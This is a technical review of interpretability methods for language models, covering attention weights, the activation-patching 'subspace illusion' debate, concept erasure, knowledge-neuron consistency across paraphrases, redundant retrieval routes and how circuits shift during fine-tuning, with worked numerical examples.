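Different attention weights can have exactly the same effect, so it is risky to read them as shares of responsibility, even though the network computes them itself and they add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). A head passes on (0.5, 0.5) whether it puts all its attention on the third token or divides it equally between the first two. Someone reading the weights would name different tokens in the two cases, although the rest of the network receives the same vector.

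A trained attention head computes its weights from the tokens, so it can't use just any weights that would give the right output. If it attends to a token, changing that token's value vector changes the head's output. The weights therefore describe a real step in the computation, but they are a less reliable measure of how much the final answer depends on each token. Measuring that requires an intervention, as when Guardieiro and colleagues increased attention to an instruction and strengthened its effect.

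Attention sinks are an extreme case. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even if it has nothing useful to pass on, so it can put most of its attention on a token with a very short value vector and add almost nothing to the activation. The first token of the prompt is often the sink in language models, which is why Davarmanesh and colleagues leave it out of the shuffles they use to compute their block scores. Wu and Summa found that in image generators, removing attention to the most-attended token had no measurable effect on how well the image matched the prompt.

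Sinks could still affect the graded labels, which use raw attention weights. Suppose the first token gets 0.90 of the attention in one prompt and 0.60 in another, and the prefix gets half of what remains in both. The labels are then 0.05 and 0.20. This fourfold difference may be correct if the label is meant to measure how much signal the head carries from the prefix, but it is an artefact of the sink if the label is meant to measure how relevant the prefix is to the prompt. A sink inside the prefix, perhaps the full stop at its end, would be a more serious problem, because a high label might then be unrelated to the concept.

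### Effects through a pathway the model does not use

Interventions seem safer than probes and attention because they show that a place can change the output. But the change may travel along a route that carries nothing in an ordinary run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, demonstrates this with a network of three neurons. For an input *x*, the neurons' activities are (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

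0 × (first neuron) + 2 × (second neuron) + 1 × (third neuron) = *x*

The third neuron does all the work. The output ignores the first neuron, and the second is always zero.

Suppose an experimenter now patches the direction (1, 1, 0), which leaves out the third neuron, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The activities in the two runs are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Patching replaces the part of the second run's activities that lies along the direction with the corresponding part from the first run, which here means adding (2, 2, 0). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the first run. The output changes because the patch turns a difference in the first neuron's activity, which depends on the input, into activity in the second neuron, which is normally silent but affects the output. An experimenter who saw only the result might conclude that the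 network stores *x* along this direction.

The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In their sentences, two people such as Mary and John go to a shop, John gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. The model uses the order of the two names to work out that the answer is Mary. The researchers trained a single direction so that patching it from a sentence with the names in the other order would make the model prefer the wrong name. They did this for the MLP in block 8 and for the running sum after that block. The MLP's output matrix discards at least three quarters of the dimensions of its input, so they also tested each direction with the discarded part removed. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

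| What they patched | MLP in block 8 | Running sum after block 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching a single direction within the MLP nearly halved the model's preference for the right answer, but patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model give that answer. If the MLP normally passed along information about the order of the names, replacing all its activations should have reduced that preference too. In the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs, patching a direction still had an effect after the part of it that the model ignores was removed, as expected.

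### The reply to the subspace illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test would also reject good directions. They apply it to the third neuron of the small network, which actually carries the signal. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't. Patching with only the first part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the full effect, so the true pathway looks like an illusion by this test.

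However, this calculation depends on the length of the vector. Patching a direction normally means using a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 removes the mismatch, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make the mismatch larger. The patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output becomes 1 + 3.2 + 0.8 = 5, the full effect. The objection still holds in another form, because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) now passes the test too. The network has only one output, so every direction that affects it has the same effective part. The small network therefore illustrates well how a patch can mislead, but it is a poor place to try the remedy. GPT-2's MLP passes on up to 768 dimensions, so the test could tell directions apart there.

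Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". Real activations vary in many directions that the next weights ignore, and Wu and colleagues see no reason why a useful direction should avoid those directions. On this view, the patch reveals a fact about how the network represents information. Makelov and colleagues concede that the neurons' roles in the small example depend partly on how the network is described, since rotating the hidden layer can swap those roles. But they expect similar directions in nearly every MLP that sits between two parts exchanging information, and find it implausible that all these MLPs represent what is being exchanged. For someone choosing where to edit, the comparison with patching the whole MLP seems more informative than the dispute over the word "illusion". It suggests that the MLP contributes little of this information in an ordinary run, even though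 editing it can have an effect.

### Keeping an edit within the natural range

An edit that produces activations no real input can cause is suspect, but this does not prove that the pathway is wrong. In the small network, natural activities always have the form (*x*, 0, *x*). The misleading patch breaks this form by producing (3, 2, 1), but patching the third neuron also breaks it, giving (1, 0, 5). A rule that edits must stay close to natural activations could therefore reject both patches.

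*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tests the related idea that edits confined to the natural range do less damage to other concepts. The method removes a concept from activations in small steps. It trains a nonlinear probe for the concept and takes the gradient of the probe's prediction, which shows how to change an activation to make the concept harder to read. It then finds the nearest natural activations, keeps only the part of the gradient along the main directions in which these neighbours differ, and limits the step to a fraction of the typical distance to them. After every eight rounds, it trains a new probe to detect what remains of the concept.

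The tests covered three concepts in 13 language models, 39 cases in total. The concepts were gender, safety, and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each test measured how far a new probe could still beat guessing, provided that accuracy on a second concept had fallen by no more than a set limit. With the limit set at three percentage points, the full method met it in 37 cases and left the probe no better than guessing on average. A version without the restriction to natural directions met the limit in 30 cases, and the probe still beat guessing by 9.8 points.

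The comparison may overstate the benefit of the restriction, because the two versions also differ in how they set the size of each step. The restricted method multiplies the activation's component along the edit direction by a number chosen separately for each activation, while the unrestricted version uses the average of these numbers, 29.31, for every activation. Suppose two activations have components of 0.02 and 1, and each should move by 1. The right multipliers are 50 and 1, but using their average, 25.5, would move the second activation by 25.5 instead of 1. Some of the unrestricted version's damage could come from this overshooting. A fairer control would move each activation by the same distance in both versions.

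Avitan and colleagues expect their argument to apply to steering too, but they tested only erasure. They also did not test whether staying in the natural range prevents misleading patches like the one in GPT-2.

### Results that depend on the settings

Wu et al. and Makelov et al. disagree about the GPT-2 result partly because they prefer different measures. The trained direction in the MLP reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7%, but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu et al., who often see success rates of around 85% in their own work, interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything.

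Both numbers can be right. Before the patch, the log-odds of the right name against the wrong one averaged about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction leaves about 1.87, or 6.5 to 1, so the right name usually remains more likely. Makelov and colleagues argue that the shift matters because three such components together could reverse the answer. A measure that counts only changed answers will miss components that contribute to an answer but don't change it on their own.

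Measuring contributions as changes in probability introduces a different distortion. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 increases a probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising them from 4 to 5 increases it only from 0.98 to 0.99. The same contribution to the log-odds therefore looks about 20 times as large when the model is undecided as when it is already confident.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Zhang and Nanda as evidence that activation patching is sensitive to the design of the experiment. In causal tracing, for example, Wei and colleagues found the strongest effects in different layers when they added noise to the relation instead of the subject. The number of layers restored together can matter just as much. If a fact returns only when layers 10 and 11 are both restored, restoring one layer at a time gives a score of zero everywhere. With windows of five layers,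 every window centred on layers 9 to 12 includes both, so the trace shows a plateau four layers wide. An experimenter restoring single layers would therefore report no location, while one using five-layer windows would report a broad location in the same network.

Redundancy can also hide a location. If two parts of the network can each produce the answer and one takes over when the other fails, switching off either alone has little effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this from the problem with probes, where many predictors fit the same limited data. Simpler probes help with that problem, but detecting redundancy requires more varied interventions, such as switching off several parts together. For settings such as the type of noise and the width of the window, the obvious safeguard is to choose them before seeing the results and also report the results under reasonable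 alternatives.

### The same checks for attention and RFM

Davarmanesh and colleagues support using attention to the prefix mainly by showing that it improves steering. This is good evidence that the method is useful, but an artefact can also be useful. For example, in the three-neuron network, the direction (1, 1, 0) controls the output perfectly but leaves out the only neuron that normally carries the signal. The next table applies the checks to the two methods, using the experiments by Davarmanesh and colleagues and by Hsu and colleagues.

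| Check | Attention to the prefix | RFM |
|---|---|---|
| Random or shuffled labels | Not faced | Not faced |
| Random weights or directions | Not faced | Partly passed |
| Influence as well as attention | Partly passed | Relevant only with graded labels |
| Pathway and natural range | Not faced | Not faced |
| Other settings | Passed on average, failed for topophiles | Mostly passed |

An easy control to add would be to shuffle the graded labels among the 200 prompts with a prefix. The predictor could still separate prompts with a prefix from those without one, but the labels would no longer show which prompts evoke the concept most strongly. If steering with the shuffled labels still scored close to 95% on Llama 3.1 8B, the benefit would not come from attention's information about individual prompts.

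RFM directions detected concepts better than random directions in Hsu and colleagues' comparison, which is partly reassuring, though the difference was small at the best block. A comparison with an untrained Llama would instead test whether detection depends on training. RFM might well detect the prefix in the untrained model too, because even random attention carries some trace of the prefix's words to the end of the prompt. Detection in a trained model is evidence of a learned concept only to the extent that it exceeds detection in the untrained one.

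There is partial evidence that attention indicates influence. Choosing tokens by attention led to better steering than choosing them by how much their activations changed, and the block scores exclude the best-known attention sink. But neither the choice of token nor the block scores account for the value vectors, and the researchers did not block attention to the prefix to see whether the concept disappeared.

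The steering itself acts on the running sum, where Makelov and colleagues think misleading directions are less likely than inside an MLP. The steering strength is more of a concern. Davarmanesh and colleagues generally chose a range of strengths whose upper end made the model's answers incomplete or incoherent, then kept the best score for each question, so some of the successful answers may come from activations far outside the natural range. Measuring the distance from each steered activation to its nearest natural neighbours, as MANCE does, would show how often this happens.

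On average over the 512 concepts, choosing tokens by their maximum or mean attention beats every fixed token with all five methods of extracting a vector. The exception is the topophiles, for which the difference in means scores 77.3% under the maximum rule but 42.9% under the mean rule, far below the 72.3% from always using the opening marker. RFM has the highest average of the five extraction methods under both attention rules and with two of the four fixed tokens. With the other two, the word "assistant" and the newline, it comes third, less than two points behind the best method.

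## Whether a location holds under rewording and further training

A locating method is run on particular prompts and one version of a model, but an edit has to work on untested phrasings and often after further fine-tuning. Even a location that is not an artefact of the method may not hold under these changes. For example, suppose one neuron supplies "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is", but other neurons supply it when the question is where the Irish government sits. Editing the first neuron would leave the second answer unchanged.

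### Paraphrases that point to different neurons

Dai and colleagues assumed that paraphrases of a fact share its knowledge neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested that assumption by searching separately for each paraphrase and computing

consistency = neurons found for at least two paraphrases / neurons found for any paraphrase

If three paraphrases give the neurons {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7}, only neuron 3 appears more than once among the seven distinct neurons, so the consistency is 1/7, or about 0.14.

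With all three locating methods the researchers tried, 77% of facts in Llama 3 8B fell below their consistency threshold, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. These shares depend on the threshold chosen, so the underlying scores are more informative. With Dai and colleagues' method, inconsistent facts in Llama 3 averaged 0.03 and consistent ones only 0.16, which means that even a "consistent" fact reuses about one neuron in six.

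Chen and colleagues conclude that for inconsistent facts the neurons are tied to the query rather than to the fact, and that attention selects which neurons a query uses. They call this query localisation. However, noise in the search could also produce low scores. All three methods build on integrated gradients, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error.

Editing gives a more direct test. The researchers erased inconsistent facts by setting the weights of selected neurons to zero. They tried selecting the neurons for a single prompt, selecting those for all the paraphrases together, and ranking neurons by their average score across paraphrases minus a penalty for how much the score varied. When the average and the penalty count equally, a neuron scoring 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 on three paraphrases gets about −0.01, while one scoring 0.35, 0.30 and 0.40 gets 0.31. The table shows the results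 for Llama 3 8B. The first three columns run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Neurons erased | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one prompt | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| From all paraphrases | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Consistent across paraphrases | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons located for one prompt hardly affects its paraphrases, and erasing every prompt's neurons affects them but doubles the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Erasing only the consistent neurons keeps most of the effect on paraphrases with little of the rise in perplexity. It averages 0.51 across the first three columns, compared with 0.43 and 0.42 for the other two edits. Even so, it fails on the original prompt about two-thirds of the time, and the comparison doesn't control for the number of neurons erased.

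The third row also qualifies the conclusion about queries. If a fact's neurons depended entirely on the wording, there would be no consistent neurons worth selecting.

### Names may be more stable than facts

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found much more stability when they looked for neurons that respond to a particular person or place regardless of the question. They ranked neurons by how strongly and consistently they responded at the end of a name, across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". In a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, the top neuron stayed the same for Barack Obama under most misspellings and for Paris in several scripts.

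Reversing and tripling the Obama neuron's activity lowered a normalised measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 and left recall about Trump at 0.996. Of 200 such neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

Some of these neurons may respond to a word more than to an entity. In the published list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, and so do Troy and Helen of Troy. Stability was much weaker outside the Qwen family. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 40 neurons passed the suppression test, and activating the neuron in place of the name recovered the right facts for only five of them.

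These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, because a model may recognise Obama in the same place every time and still use different neurons to answer different questions about him.

### Two routes to the same answer

Redundancy can make a location unreliable even when the prompt stays the same. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the blocks that must process a name before the model can answer a question about it. For example, Llama 3.1 8B completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". The researchers let a few blocks process Merkel's name and gave the other blocks activations for Bill Gates instead. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the other blocks to process Merkel's name.

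The test covered 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama and Qwen3 8B. The first search looked for the earliest sufficient route, which ended on average at about block 5 in Llama and block 8 in Qwen. When allowed to run deeper, the search found a different route for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These routes ended at about block 14 in Llama and block 18 in Qwen. Different routes may still share some blocks.

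Redundancy hides a part from methods that switch off one part at a time, but it can also mislead methods that restore parts. Suppose routes A and B each supply "German" with strength 1, and the model uses the stronger signal:

| Working routes | Strength of "German" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| A only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

When either of two routes through a network is enough to produce an answer, the answer is lost only if both are removed. A method that breaks both routes and then restores one at a time recovers the answer each time, so it gives each route full credit. Causal tracing works this way, so it can identify a location whose removal would have no effect.

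Suppose an edit makes route A supply "Italian" with strength 2, while route B still supplies "German" with strength 1. The model answers "Italian". If a reworded prompt activates A only 40% as much, "Italian" drops to 0.8 and the model answers "German" again. This is one way an edit could succeed on its own prompt and fail on a paraphrase.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that redundancy also helps explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts away from the traced layers. An edit may work because it interrupts a necessary processing stage, wherever the fact is stored. But they caution that the model may never use the deeper routes in ordinary runs. Their interventions often send an activation past several blocks, so a later block receives it in a form it would not normally get. When they gave the skipped blocks an earlier activation for Merkel instead of one for Gates, the deeper routes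 in Llama ended at about block 18 instead of 14. The experiment is good evidence that the model can recall a fact in several ways, but weaker evidence about where those routes lie.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports similar redundancy for whole circuits. Across six tasks, two circuits for the same task shared only 4–6% of their connections but 49–67% of their components. Much of the component overlap could be due to chance, because each circuit contained more than half of the model's components. On one task, the circuits contained 67.7% and 73.0% of the components. Two random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54%, and the actual overlap was 64.2%.

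### How circuits move during fine-tuning

Training can move a location even if the prompts never change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while fine-tuning them on one task and on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions meant to preserve other abilities. Their components were single weight matrices: those of each attention head and those of each MLP. They measured a connection's effect, I, by how much the output changed when they intervened on it, and defined

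circuit distance = Σ |I after training − I before training|

with a scaling factor to make tasks comparable. If three connections have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before training and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 after it, the distance before scaling is 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8.

A second measure, circuit stability, tests whether the circuit depends on which examples are used to find it. The researchers find the circuit twice, each time with a random fifth of the task's data, and correlate the two rankings of connections.

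The table gives distances for Mistral, in units of 0.00001. The induction task is to continue a repeated pattern, FEVER and zsRE contain facts, and the gender task is to choose the pronoun that fits a name.

| Task | Attention | MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Gender | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Attention moved about twice as far as the MLPs on the first two tasks and more than twice as far on the factual ones, though the gender task was an exception. Circuits also moved when Mistral was trained on film-review sentences it already classified without error, with an attention distance of 1.05, compared with 1.12 for the ordinary sentiment data.

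*Navigating by Old Maps* attributes the difference to the roles of attention and MLPs. Attention carries skills such as copying a pattern, while MLPs store knowledge across far more weights, which should make that knowledge harder to displace.

The choice of units may also contribute. Under this scheme, the model has about 4,000 attention matrices and 64 MLP matrices. The formula as printed adds up changes without dividing by the number of connections, which would favour larger totals for attention. The distance also might not reflect a fact moving between neurons within the same MLP matrix. The results therefore suggest that facts tend to stay in the same blocks, but don't show whether they stay in the same neurons.

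Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, saw a related pattern when they trained models on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks. Connections in the circuits changed two to three times as much as components, the early layers changed least, and the changes shrank as training went on. Some of the gap between connections and components comes from how change is measured, because a component stays in a circuit as long as one of its connections does.

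### Located sites against random ones

If circuits move during training, updating only the components that matter now could freeze some that will matter later. *Navigating by Old Maps* tests this by training 800 located components, about a fifth of the total, and comparing the results with those from training 800 random components with the same ratio of attention to MLPs. On arithmetic, both methods did better than training the whole model, but neither clearly beat the other. With 500 to 4,000 components, accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 for located components and from 0.72 to 0.75 for random ones.

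Accuracy on OpenBookQA was 0.24 to 0.27 for both, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. These scores therefore provide little evidence about whether location protects other abilities.

The researchers expected location to matter more for knowledge, because MLP circuits move less. They made Mistral unlearn either biology knowledge or induction. Below, "forgotten" is the share of answers the model got wrong after unlearning, and "kept" is its accuracy on OpenBookQA.

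| Trained components | Biology forgotten | Kept | Induction forgotten | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Located | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

Located sites beat random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on keeping for biology, and by 0.3 and 0.8 for induction. This pattern matches the prediction, but even the larger advantage, for biology, is small. Restricting the training also made circuits move further. For induction, the attention distance was 1.25 when all components were trained and 1.56 when only the located ones were.

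Something other than movement could also explain the weak advantage. Lee and colleagues found that training the wrong neurons worked about as well as training the right ones, even when they knew exactly where the knowledge was. Perhaps 800 components almost anywhere give training enough freedom, in which case updating the locations wouldn't help much either.

### Predicting the future location

In one experiment in *Navigating by Old Maps*, the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the result, then went back to the original model and trained only that circuit's components. For arithmetic, they report substantial accuracy gains on both the target task and OpenBookQA. Choosing components from the later circuit apparently does help, which supports their explanation over the idea that any 800 components would work as well.

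But this requires a full round of fine-tuning to find out what to fine-tune. It shows how much a good forecast might help, at least on one task, but leaves open how to make one. The method used by Wang and colleagues has the same limitation. They gave more trainable weights to the layers whose connections had changed most during fine-tuning, which improved performance by an average of 2.46% over the usual equal allocation.

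Gradients show which weights training would change first, so they may help predict the effects of further training without a trial run. On the gender task, a circuit found by a form of attribution patching led to 91% accuracy, compared with 88% and 84% for two other ways of finding circuits. The evidence for gradients is still weak, however, because on arithmetic the same method led to 73%, compared with 71% and 74% for the other two.

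### When to search again

Some locations can stay the same after ordinary instruction tuning. Yona and colleagues repeated their search in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 and found the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 names.

In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) tracked regions of activation space instead of neurons. They described each concept by the average direction of its activations, the spread around that direction, and a range of lengths. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and on questions about images left most of these regions nearly unchanged, although a few became tighter at particular layers. But a region can stay stable without identifying its concept. For most of the visual concepts, examples without the concept fell inside the region almost as often as examples with it. The regions for particular words were much more distinctive.

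An edit can also stay in place while its effect disappears. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) wrote a direction for brief answers into the weights of five models, then fine-tuned them on general instructions. Three models kept giving brief answers, but two largely or completely returned to their original answer length. Fine-tuning had reversed less than 1% of the weight change, so the two models had evidently learned another way to produce longer answers. The behaviour therefore needs testing even when the edited weights are intact.

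A skill that depends on attention, such as continuing a pattern or doing arithmetic, needs to be located again after any substantial fine-tuning. For a fact, the old block is a reasonable first guess, but the old neurons are not, especially if the search used only one wording. Reusing an old location seems safest for names in Qwen2.5. Model families differed, including in their block scores for attention to a prefix, which is a reason to test even the result for names before applying it to another model.

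A low-compute check is to run the search on two random halves of the prompts, in both the old model and the new one. If the locations differ no more between models than between halves, there is no evidence that training moved the location. If the halves disagree within the same model, the location is too imprecise to show whether it moved.
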